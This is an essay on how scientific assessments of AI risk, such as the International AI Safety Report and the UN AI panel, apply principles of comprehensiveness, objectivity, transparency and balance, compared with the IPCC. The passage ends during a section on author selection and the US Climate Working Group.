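# Principles for scientific assessments of AI risk: comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and balance in practice

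## What a scientific assessment is and what the four principles ask

A scientific assessment is a report for policymakers in which appointed experts review the published research on a question, judge how reliable it is, and describe what it supports and where specialists disagree. Governments have used such reports for decades in climate policy and later in biodiversity policy, and since 2024 they have had them for artificial intelligence (AI). The bodies behind these reports promise, in words largely taken from climate science, that the result will be comprehensive, objective, transparent and balanced. These principles are easy to agree to, but the founding documents mostly don't explain what they require.

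A scientific assessment evaluates existing research rather than adding new results. The UN General Assembly, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of a scientific panel on AI, asked for reports "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The distinction is not always strict in practice. For the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used capability forecasts and scenarios that they had developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, which is closer to new research than to reviewing existing work.

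An advocate starts with a course of action in mind and collects evidence for it, which is honest as long as everyone knows that the evidence was chosen this way. An assessor must also give readers the evidence against that course of action, and makes no recommendations.

A company's risk report on its own model is harder to tell apart from an assessment, because it can be technically excellent and may contain the only available data. But the company chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish, and it has a product to sell, so its report is part of the evidence that assessors have to judge. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

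### Three bodies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, when the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up. Volunteer experts write its reports in cycles of six to seven years, and governments then endorse them.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks or can be adapted to do them.

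The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN AI panel (the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence) in February 2026. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting.

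### The founding texts side by side

The IPCC's governing principles date back to a 12-point text of 1991. Paragraph 2 of the current version (IPCC 1998, amended several times since) commits the panel to assess the relevant information "on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis". None of the 19 paragraphs defines these adjectives. The list omits "balanced", but governments "accept" a full report when they find that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, as Olivier Leclerc explains in *Procedures*, a chapter on the IPCC's rules.

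The UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* described the new report's principles as "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC. It named comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and "scientific assessment" as the foundations, with a balanced assessment as the outcome. Paragraphs 3 to 11 of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles, which are more specific than the IPCC's.

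| Text | Comprehensive | Objective | Transparent | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, principles | All information relevant to the risk of human-induced climate change, its impacts and the options for response | "Objective", without elaboration | "Open and transparent", without elaboration | Geographic balance in the governing bureaux; differing scientific views appear in reports "as appropriate in the context" |
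| UK government, principles for the AI Safety Report | Capabilities and risks of the systems in scope | "Objectivity and impartiality" in evaluating evidence | Open process; sources; contributors' interests | Word absent; experts with "a breadth of views" |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 | Word absent; "opportunities, risks and impacts" outside the military domain | Word absent; "scientific credibility and rigour" | Public record of donations; candidates disclose conflicts of interest | Geography and gender of members |
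| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, preliminary report | Disclaims "the full scope"; takes "some of the most pressing" issues | "Strictly scientific, non-political mandate" | Names of donors and secretariat staff | No "undue bias towards optimism or pessimism" |

The British text is the most detailed, but it leaves key terms undefined. Reports should be comprehensive for the systems "determined to be in scope", and a later paragraph gives the chair the final decision on scope. Reports should also cite "only high-quality sources", but the text gives no criterion for quality, even though the same paragraph says that some sources in the field will lack peer review.

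The status of the principles is also unclear. The government called for them to be reviewed before any further report, and its rules on organisation and procedure applied only to the two versions of the first report. In October 2025 the change log on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024) listed a single update since publication, a new list of advisory panel members dated 4 July 2025. Any revision of the principles made before the second full report came out in February 2026 does not appear to be public. Practice may have changed anyway. The 2024 rules gave the chair the final say on content and wording, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team that "jointly had full discretion", with the chair bearing ultimate responsibility.

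In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly used none of the four words as a standard for the reports. It listed "independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity and inclusive participation" without defining them. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a fuller set of operative principles and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. Oweke took part in the UN's AI negotiations on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries, but the resolution's text supports his account. The UN AI panel has to write its own rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of member states decides those of the IPCC.

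### Relevant to policy, without prescribing it

All three bodies also hold that an assessment should not prescribe policy. The IPCC's reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal objectively with facts relevant to particular policies. The AI Safety Report "will not make policy recommendations". The General Assembly wants its panel's work to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

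Under this rule, an assessor may write that a measure would have a certain effect, because evidence can support or undermine that claim. Whether to take the measure also depends on what people value and what they are willing to give up for it, so the assessor leaves that decision to the reader. The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains both a claim about effects and a recommendation on the same page. The panel writes that wider access to computing power and investment in more languages "would reduce dependency for lagging countries", which is relevant and non-prescriptive, whether or not it is true. The sentence "Proactive investment is needed", a few lines earlier, is a recommendation about the languages and cultures that current systems leave out.

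A report can also steer readers through its selection of material, so searching it for the word "should" will not settle whether it is neutral. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel emphasised the inadequacy of governance frameworks and gave little weight to instruments already in operation, such as the EU AI Act. They fear that this emphasis pushes states towards discretionary intervention. One can doubt that prediction and still accept that selection affects neutrality.

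### Working definitions

Nobody can check a report against an adjective, so each principle needs a version that a reader could apply with the document open.

Comprehensiveness only makes sense relative to a declared scope, because no report covers everything about AI. An omission is a fault only if the authors undertook to cover the subject or had no good reason to leave it out. An assessment is comprehensive if its authors state which systems, risks, benefits, regions and period they cover, and give either a finding or an admission that the evidence is lacking for each item. Bengio and colleagues restrict the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects they dropped, so readers can check the report against its scope. The UN AI panel's formula, "some of the most pressing" opportunities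 and risks, is much harder to check against because any selection could satisfy it.

Objectivity is the most difficult of the four principles because the word has several meanings. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none of them reduces to any other. On her account, all its uses share the rhetorical force of "I endorse this and you should too". A panel that calls its own report objective is therefore asking for trust, and readers can fairly ask what reasons it gives for that trust.

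Most people take objectivity to mean that the assessors' hopes, employers and politics have not biased the conclusions. Nobody can inspect this directly, least of all the assessors, so assessment bodies rely on meanings of the word that leave evidence to check. In a procedural sense, a finding is objective if the assessors reached it by stated rules that another team could follow to roughly the same result. Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), emphasised criticism instead. For her, objectivity belongs to a community of inquirers more than to any one of them, and a community is more objective the better it meets four conditions: recognised places for criticism, shared standards to argue by, real responses to criticism, and a fairly equal distribution of intellectual authority.

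An assessment can easily satisfy one of these senses but not another. Suppose a team publishes its search rule and follows it exactly, but the rule admits only journals in English. Anyone who repeats the search will get the same skewed results. This is a real concern for AI, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that the evidence on impacts is concentrated in high-income, English-language settings. A critic from outside those settings might catch the fault, if someone asks her and the team has to answer.

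For much of its history, the IPCC has added procedures in response to criticism. In 1996 critics accused some lead authors of breaking the rules and sidelining sceptical views. The IPCC responded by creating review editors, who ensure that authors properly consider review comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Leclerc remarks that people trained as scientists would rather have argued about the substance. He also warns against treating procedures as descriptions of what people do.

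A usable test of objectivity combines the three senses. A report passes if its writers judge evidence of danger and evidence of safety by the same stated standard, another team could retrace the steps from sources to findings, and outside critics were heard, with the outcome available for readers to look up. A report that passes still involves value judgments, since even deciding how much evidence is enough depends on which mistake would do more harm (philosophers call this inductive risk).

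Transparency can concern the process, the reasoning or the interests of the people involved. The UK government promised a publicly known process, subject to confidentiality and security classification, and openness about sources and interests. On reasoning, the closest it came was to ask authors to acknowledge the limits of their evidence and explain why experts disagree. Reasoning is easy to neglect because a body can publish a great deal about itself without showing how it got from the evidence to a conclusion. The UN AI panel reports a three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings, and it names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues could not find the size and conditions of the donations, members' individual declarations of interest, or an account of how the panel settles its text when members disagree. Members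 must disclose their interests to the UN, but that does not make the declarations public. Tucker and colleagues rightly add that none of this is evidence of capture, though it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether capture has occurred.

An assessment is transparent if an outsider can find out from its public record who decided on each main finding, what evidence they used, what steps they followed, and what ties they had.

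Balance can refer to an assessment's authors, its topics or the weight it gives to competing views, and an assessment can achieve one kind without the others. The General Assembly required geographical and gender balance among the panel's members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The resulting panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, but they could still all share one side of a scientific dispute. The International AI Safety Report is deliberately unbalanced in its topics. It covers risks and acknowledges in one paragraph that the benefits are significant, a choice its scope can justify.

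The UN AI panel is the only one of the three bodies to define balance, as "a commitment to evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This amounts to freedom from bias, and the definition gives no way to tell how much bias is undue. It also covers only disputes between optimists and pessimists, and many disputes are of another kind. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report foregrounds frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives thin treatment to the harms and inequalities of existing systems, a pattern that mirrors the research agendas of some prominent members. Both topics concern the dangers of AI, so a panel could be neutral between optimism and pessimism and still give them the wrong proportions of attention.

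A better definition is that a report is balanced if it gives each position space and confidence in proportion to the evidence for it, and if its authors explain how they judged that evidence. Giving equal space to positions with very unequal evidence is false balance. Balance in the choice of people and topics is simpler to check, using a published list of authors with their fields and regions and published reasons for choosing the topics.

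### Why users care

The principles are meant to help an assessment inform decisions. In a 2003 paper on science for sustainable development, David Cash and colleagues argued that scientific information tends to influence decisions when the people concerned find it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient when it is relevant to the choices these people face, credible when its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, and legitimate when they see the process that produced it as fair, unbiased and respectful of differing values and interests.

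The four principles support salience, credibility and legitimacy in different ways. A well-chosen scope makes a report salient, and so does the rule against prescribing policy, as long as the report remains useful to people making decisions. Repeatable procedures and visible reasoning support credibility. Legitimacy depends on who the authors are, what interests they have and whether dissenters were heard. A scientifically excellent report can therefore go unread in many countries' ministries because nobody from those countries took part in it.

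Governments ranked the three qualities differently when the General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel. Digital Watch reports in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* that the United Kingdom said the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence and rigour and on its ability to reflect diverse perspectives. Iran wanted the voice of developing countries heard. China asked for capacity-building to be treated as a "core issue", which concerns salience.

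Improving one quality can weaken another. Oweke describes the central dilemma as how close an assessment should be to governments, since too much involvement compromises its scientific credibility and complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policymakers. In the negotiations over the UN AI panel, developing countries argued for a light link through which governments could give administrative guidance, while the Global North opposed any channel of influence. Speed involves a similar trade-off, because an annual report can keep up with AI in a way that a six-year cycle cannot, but the longer cycle allows time for the extensive review on which the IPCC's credibility partly rests.

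The principles can also conflict when only a developer can produce the evidence. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An assessment that covers malicious use would hardly be comprehensive without this finding, and Bengio and colleagues report it. But outsiders generally cannot repeat such tests, so the finding falls short on procedural objectivity. Tucker and colleagues raise the same problem with the UN AI panel, which warns about developers' self-assessment but, they argue, relies heavily on evidence from developers without explaining how it corrects for the source. Authors can keep the finding and state who ran the tests and what outsiders could not verify. Readers can then decide how much to discount it, although the tests still cannot be repeated.

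## Deciding what the assessment covers

If an assessment can be comprehensive only relative to a declared scope, it matters a good deal who sets that scope. Scoping means choosing an assessment's subjects, boundaries and chapters before anyone writes it. A subject left out at this stage gets no author, literature search or reviewers, and readers of the finished report may never notice that it is missing.

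### From mandate to outline

The IPCC has the most developed procedure. Its member governments, which meet as "the Panel", set its mandate, human-induced climate change. They decide when to begin a new assessment and elect a Bureau of experts to lead the work for the whole cycle. Under the IPCC's procedures (2018), preparation of a report starts with a scoping meeting. The Bureau asks governments and observer organisations for nominations and selects the specialists who will attend. They draft an outline, which is mostly a list of chapter titles with bullet points under them. The search for authors begins only after governments approve the outline.

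The IPCC approved outlines for the three working group volumes of its Fifth Assessment Report (on the physical science, impacts and reducing emissions) at a session in Bali. Specialists met in Liège in August 2010 to outline the synthesis report, and governments agreed on that outline in Busan.

The IPCC also writes special reports on single topics. The Panel decides their scope, outline and work plan, and according to the IPCC it may consult policymakers and other users about which issues matter to them. Outside bodies can also request special reports. The 2015 Paris climate conference invited one on 1.5 °C of warming, and the Panel accepted in April 2016, according to IISD, a research organisation that covers UN negotiations. The IPCC has a non-binding framework to guide the Panel in setting priorities among possible special reports, meant to save resources and meet users' needs.

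When governments approve a report's scope, the report is more likely to cover questions their ministries have. But governments can also use that approval to exclude an awkward subject before anyone has gathered evidence on it.

The International AI Safety Report has no such vote. The British rules of 2024 gave the chair the final decision on scope, and the 2026 edition seems to have worked similarly. Two advisers helped Bengio during a planning phase from February to July 2025. The experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues. In his foreword, Bengio writes that he and his team narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", but he doesn't say whom they consulted or what those people asked for. This arrangement is fast and protects the scope from diplomatic bargaining. But the choice of subjects can reflect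 the priorities of a few people, so readers need published reasons for it.

The UN General Assembly set the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the panel had full discretion over what went into its report. The panel mentions no scoping stage in its account of the process. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether the panel sets its own agenda. Governments may gain more influence later, because the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

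### Where the AI assessments draw the line

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the scope of the 2026 report from its focus. The scope is general-purpose AI, meaning systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Besides chatbots, this includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. A program built only to sort job applications would be outside the scope, even if it affected many people.

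Bengio and colleagues focus the assessment on "emerging risks". Earlier editions covered more, though none covered everything. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was already limited to general-purpose AI and was not meant to assess all of that technology's effects on society or its benefits. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope further because, they say, policymakers most need help where scientific evidence is most limited, and because other assessments, including the UN panel's, can cover the broader concerns.

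The first reason doesn't clearly separate the subjects the report covers from those it omits. The report drops bias but keeps AI-generated media, even though it lists the harms from such media among those with robust evidence. The second reason is stronger, but it makes the report's coverage depend on other people's work. The Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 summit text behind the series, named fairness, privacy and human rights alongside the frontier risks.

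The assessment's chapter on risks covers eight risks in about 51 pages, according to the table of contents. Malicious use takes up 26 of those pages, malfunctions 13, and systemic risks (the effects of widespread use on jobs and human autonomy) 12. Loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, has the longest section at about eight pages, even though the assessment concludes that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it.

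Resolution 79/325 limits the UN panel's activities to "the non-military domain", so its preliminary report leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. This limit is hard to apply in practice because the same model can help a soldier and a criminal. The panel excludes the malicious use of biological and chemical technologies to the extent that it concerns the military, but lists their use by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Whether evidence about what a model can contribute to a weapon is in scope therefore depends on who might use the weapon.

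*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also leaves out military uses, but as a choice of focus, and it acknowledges that they are an important part of AI safety governance. The AI Safety Report's risk chapter has no section on them either. There is a case for each exclusion, but a policymaker who reads all three reports will find no systematic assessment of AI in war.

The UN panel chose its own subjects within the civilian domain. It calls them "some of the most pressing" without giving reasons, but it does explain why it focuses mainly on general-purpose systems. They are the ones now spreading at scale, although the panel notes that task-specific AI brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined and the data exist.

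### The dispute over emphasis

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it selected and ranked its topics. They argue that readers otherwise can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who sits on the panel. As evidence, they cite what they see as an imbalance between coverage of catastrophic risk and coverage of the harms of existing systems.

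The contents list gives only weak support for that imbalance. Of the panel's eight main findings, three concern unequal access to AI and its benefits, and one concerns human rights. None of the eight has catastrophic risk in its heading. The 18-page chapter on findings by domain gives about three pages to human rights, information and democracy, about two to culture, autonomy and child safety, and three to security and the environment together. Page counts are a crude measure, and the executive summary's warning of "catastrophic outcomes" could give readers a different impression. But the complaint about method holds even if the complaint about proportions does not, because the panel doesn't explain why economic implications, for instance, get about one page.

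The panel's choices are defensible. It had three months between its first meeting and the deadline for its report, which had to be ready for a UN meeting of governments in July, and that was too little time to survey many subjects properly. A severe and possibly irreversible harm can also deserve attention before there is any record of it happening, whereas regulators and courts already deal with many of the familiar harms. The panel called its report preliminary, listed the areas where evidence is lacking, and announced further briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, which are among the subjects that critics said were thinly covered. It could have explained its choices in a page, listing the topics it considered and its reasons for ordering them as it did.

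The panel's definition of AI has drawn a different objection. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces how official definitions have come to leave out the people who build the systems. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's 2024 AI Act restored "designed to operate". The UN panel's definition contains neither phrase and mentions no objectives. In the panel's words, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and modern ones learn "from experience represented by data".

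Salvaggio worries that an assessment's definition of AI shapes what its authors look for. If they define AI as something that perceives and acts by itself, they will study its behaviour and pay less attention to the companies that chose its training data, goals and uses. He thinks this approach reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk.

This describes the wording accurately, but the explanation is less convincing. By Salvaggio's own comparison, the OECD had removed the human objectives three years earlier, and "learning from experience" has been ordinary vocabulary in machine learning for decades. Caution about "human-defined objectives" also has a technical basis, because a system trained on data can end up pursuing goals that nobody wrote down. The builders do appear elsewhere in the UN report. One of its main findings is that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models,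 and Salvaggio quotes a passage attributing harm chiefly to design and deployment decisions. Still, the panel could meet most of his objection without losing anything by adding a few words on who designs, trains and deploys the systems.

### Counting what a report covers

Arguments about emphasis often rest on impressions, but climate researchers have tried to measure it by counting. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues counted every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment volumes and its special reports up to 2020. They compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability if carbon dioxide in the air reached 700 parts per million, a level that many scenarios exceed by the end of the century. They took the probabilities from a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman.

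On these estimates, warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but got just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10% and got less than 1%. Over half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C.

The method is easy to repeat, but the result depends on several choices. Many high temperatures in the text don't refer to global warming. One volume mentions 8 °C three times, but one mention refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature that salmon prefer. Counting such mentions makes high warming look better covered than it is. Including the special report on 1.5 °C, which governments had asked for, has the opposite effect because it inflates the count for that figure. The probabilities also depend heavily on the assumed concentration. Mentions and probabilities roughly match at 550 ppm once the special report is left out, and the authors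 expected the climate policies and plans of the time to lead to about that level. They stress that the mismatch is large at 600 ppm and above, and they present the study as a starting point for discussion.

A follow-up paper, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), extended the count to all IPCC reports published by April 2022. It found that the first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C, while the fifth and sixth leaned strongly towards the lower range. Only 14% of the mentions in the sixth were above 2 °C. The special report on 1.5 °C accounts for little of this shift, because removing it would only lower the share of mentions that refer to 1.5 °C in the sixth assessment from 49% to 45%.

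The likely cause is the Paris Agreement of 2015, which made 1.5 °C and 2 °C the official targets. Counting mentions can't distinguish a change in what scientists study from a change in how often authors refer to a target. It also misses passages that discuss high warming by naming an emissions scenario instead of a temperature, such as RCP8.5, which leads to a little over 4 °C. The two studies show convincingly that the temperatures named in IPCC reports have followed the policy agenda, but they are weaker evidence that the IPCC has neglected the effects of high warming.

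Giving every level of warming the same number of pages would be no improvement. 10 °C would get as much space as 2 °C, and splitting or merging categories would change the allocation. Allocating space in proportion to probability is also a poor target, because harm matters too. Suppose one outcome has a 50% chance and another has a 10% chance but would do ten times the damage. The less likely outcome then has twice the expected damage (0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.5 × 1 = 0.5). Even expected damage alone does not determine how many pages a subject needs. A large danger that everyone understands may need only a paragraph, while a smaller one with contradictory evidence may need a chapter. Where hardly any studies exist, extra pages could only add speculation.

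A sensible allocation of coverage therefore considers how likely and how harmful an outcome is, whether the reader's decisions can affect it, and how much explanation the evidence needs. Counting can reveal departures from that allocation, which the authors should be able to justify. This check is harder for AI because there is no accepted probability distribution to compare the counts with, so a written account of the ranking is more important than it is in climate science.

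### What a full list looks like

An assessment team needs a list of risks to check against if it wants to know what it has left out. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is one such list, compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. A systematic search found 43 of the documents, and experts later recommended the other 31. The compilers sorted the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

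On average, the 74 documents covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Over three-quarters dealt with the safety and failures of AI systems. Only 7% dealt with risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% with the welfare of AI systems.

Laid against the repository's domains, the section headings and stated exclusions of the two main AI assessments look roughly like this:

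| Domain | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Bias dropped | Human rights |
| Privacy and security | Privacy dropped | Human rights; security |
| Misinformation | Influence and manipulation | Erosion of shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks | Security; military uses excluded |
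| Human–computer interaction | Human autonomy | Autonomy and child safety |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Labour market; environment dropped | Economy, unequal access, environment |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Reliability, loss of control | Agents, reliability |

When scoping a report, authors could go through all 24 subdomains in this way and record a reason for each one they leave out. The repository also classifies the risks by cause, which is relevant to Salvaggio's complaint. Its compilers attributed 42% of the risks to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% to those of humans, with the rest mixed or unclear. They acknowledge that this division is a simplification, since many risks arise from people and systems together.

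A team cannot use the repository to decide which risks to put first, because it has no information on how likely or severe the risks are or how they interact. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this as a trade-off for its breadth. The number of entries on a subject shows how often writers have listed it, and the 1,725 entries include many versions of the same risk. The repository also leaves out documents in languages other than English and those about a single sector or country. It covers only risks, so the UN panel, whose mandate includes opportunities, would need a comparable list of benefits.

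### What breadth costs

Every additional subject needs pages, authors and reviewers. The AI Safety Report averages a little over six pages on each of its eight risks. At that rate, a chapter on all 24 subdomains would run to about 150 pages, three times the chapter's present length, not counting the material on capabilities and safeguards. Authors can write less on each subject, as the UN panel did when it covered seven domains in 18 pages, but two or three pages per domain leave little room to describe how a study worked or why two studies disagree.

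The IPCC's broad coverage requires long assessment cycles, since the relevant peer-reviewed papers number in the tens of thousands by its own count. A long process also ties authors to an old outline. Specialists outlined the synthesis report in Liège in 2010, and it appeared in 2014. An AI report published in October 2026 from a four-year-old outline would have been planned before ChatGPT was released.

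One way to limit these drawbacks is to combine a broad report with narrow ones, as the IPCC does with its special reports and the UN panel intends to do with its thematic briefs. Another is to divide the subjects between institutions, as Bengio and colleagues intended when they left the wider effects of AI to others. Someone then needs to check that each subject is covered. Copyright, for example, was dropped from the AI Safety Report and has no heading in the UN panel's report either.

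## Choosing authors and handling their interests

Once an assessment has an outline, selectors choose its authors. They look for expertise on every subject in the outline, people from different regions and backgrounds, and a range of views on disputed questions, since two qualified people can judge the same study differently. Because the number of authors is limited, selectors have to trade these aims off against each other. For example, the leading specialists on a narrow topic may all work in two or three countries, and they may agree with each other partly because they trained in the same places.

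### Who picks the authors

The table compares the three bodies already described with the US National Academies, private institutions that advise the American government on science.

| Body | Who puts names forward | Who chooses | What the rules ask of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, observer organisations, Bureau members | The Bureau of the working group concerned | Range of views and backgrounds, regions, gender, newcomers as well as experienced authors |
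| US National Academies | Academy members, staff, outside experts | The Academies' leadership | Expertise for the task and a balance of perspectives |
| International AI Safety Report (2024 rules) | No formal nomination of writers | The chair, with advice from the secretariat | Range of backgrounds and expertise |
| UN AI panel | Anyone, through an open call; governments may also nominate | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Expertise, disciplines, regions, gender; no more than two members per nationality or affiliation |

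In August 2025, the IPCC announced 664 authors and review editors for its seventh assessment, chosen from 3,771 nominees. About half came from developing countries or economies in transition. Most nominations pass through governments, which can screen out candidates, but observer organisations can also nominate scientists if a government is reluctant to. When the US government stayed out of the process in 2025, an alliance of American universities nominated scientists instead.

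Before the work begins, the National Academies post the names and biographies of provisional committee members and take public comments for 20 days. Critics can point out a missing discipline or an undeclared tie while it is still easy to change the committee.

The British rules for the AI Safety Report have no such stage. Under the UK government's 2024 text, the chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and the only public step is publishing their names. A chair can assemble a capable team in weeks this way, which suits a report due in a few months. But people tend to recruit from the circles they know, so the team may share the chair's view of which problems matter. An advisory panel of government nominees offsets this somewhat, although its members comment on drafts and don't choose the writers.

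The UN ran the most open competition. Its call for candidates lasted from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The UN's digital office, its telecommunication agency (ITU) and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, as the Secretary-General explained in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Members serve for three years. About one applicant in 65 got a seat, compared with more than one nominee in six at the IPCC, though the IPCC's nominees had already passed a first selection.

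The UN's *Panel Members* page lists two members under the United States, the maximum allowed. But according to their biographies, at least seven members work mainly for American universities or companies, including members listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A Senegalese scientist who teaches at Princeton may well see problems that her colleagues miss, though she shares their grant system and professional network, which a limit on nationality doesn't take into account.

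Expertise is also uneven. Most members are computer scientists, and only one of the 40 biographies mentions economics, that of Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. This may partly explain why the panel's preliminary report covers economics only briefly, although short biographies leave a lot out.

Unlike the IPCC's and the British rules, the UN's stated selection criteria don't mention points of view, so they don't prevent a one-sided panel. But such a criterion could also be misused, because a selector who asks candidates what they think can pick those with convenient answers.

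### Interests and opinions

Selectors also have to ask what a candidate stands to gain. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review of its procedures recommended one. The policy defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give some person or organisation an unfair advantage. It distinguishes conflict from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. Someone who believes a view is correct and gains nothing personally from it has no conflict under the policy. The IPCC manages bias by putting people with different perspectives on the same team. The National Academies make the same distinction between conflict and bias.

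The distinction is useful because conflicts and opinions need different remedies. An author who owns shares in a company can sell them, but an author who has argued for 20 years that a risk is overrated can't put that conviction aside, and there is no reason why she should. Instead, her team needs a colleague who disagrees with her. Conflicts and opinions sometimes overlap, because a scientist's reputation, grants and invitations may depend on a thesis being right, and no disclosure form captures that well.

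The mildest way to handle an interest is to disclose it privately. At the IPCC, authors, review editors and Bureau members disclose their interests on a form that the organisation keeps confidential, and a standing committee oversees the policy. The IPCC can keep an author whose conflict cannot be resolved only if the author's contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable. Confidentiality makes people more willing to report sensitive matters, such as a spouse's job, but readers have to trust that the committee looked carefully.

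Publishing experts' declarations of interests lets outsiders check them. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Anyone can look up an expert and compare the declaration with the expert's papers and company roles.

Disclosure alone can backfire, though. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive than when they could hide it, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A scientific committee is a very different setting, because colleagues can challenge an exaggeration, but the result is still a good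 reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Recusal goes further, because it keeps people out of decisions related to their interests. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances by whether they can cause cancer, has unusually clear rules for this. Its Preamble (last revised in 2019) separates the members of a working group from "invited specialists", who have critical knowledge but also a conflict of interest. Invited specialists may answer questions and contribute background, but may not draft text on cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Observers, who often come from industry, can't draft or evaluate either. IARC publishes the list of participants before the meeting and the relevant interests in the finished volume.

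The rule also covers interests outside industry. When IARC evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, the statistician Christopher Portier attended as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for an environmental group.

The EMA uses both recusal and exclusion, the strictest measure. It bars current employees of drug companies, and people with current financial interests in them, from its scientific work. For past ties, the restrictions depend on the kind of interest, how long ago it ended and the expert's proposed role. Many ties no longer lead to restrictions after about three years, but a person who led the development of a medicine is permanently barred from working on that product. The agency can still hear an expert with a conflict of interest as a witness, who gives evidence and leaves before the committee deliberates.

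Rules that exclude experts because of their interests can themselves distort a panel, depending on which interests they cover. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, saying this would protect their independence. The rule removed many academics who studied pollution but left industry scientists eligible. A federal court struck it down in 2020.

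### The Climate Working Group

The US Department of Energy's 2025 Climate Working Group is an example of an official choosing authors who mostly share one minority view. Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five people without a public call for candidates: the atmospheric scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin, and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five had relevant publications and were known for arguing that mainstream climate science overstates the danger. The group started work in early April with a deadline of 28 May and met in private.

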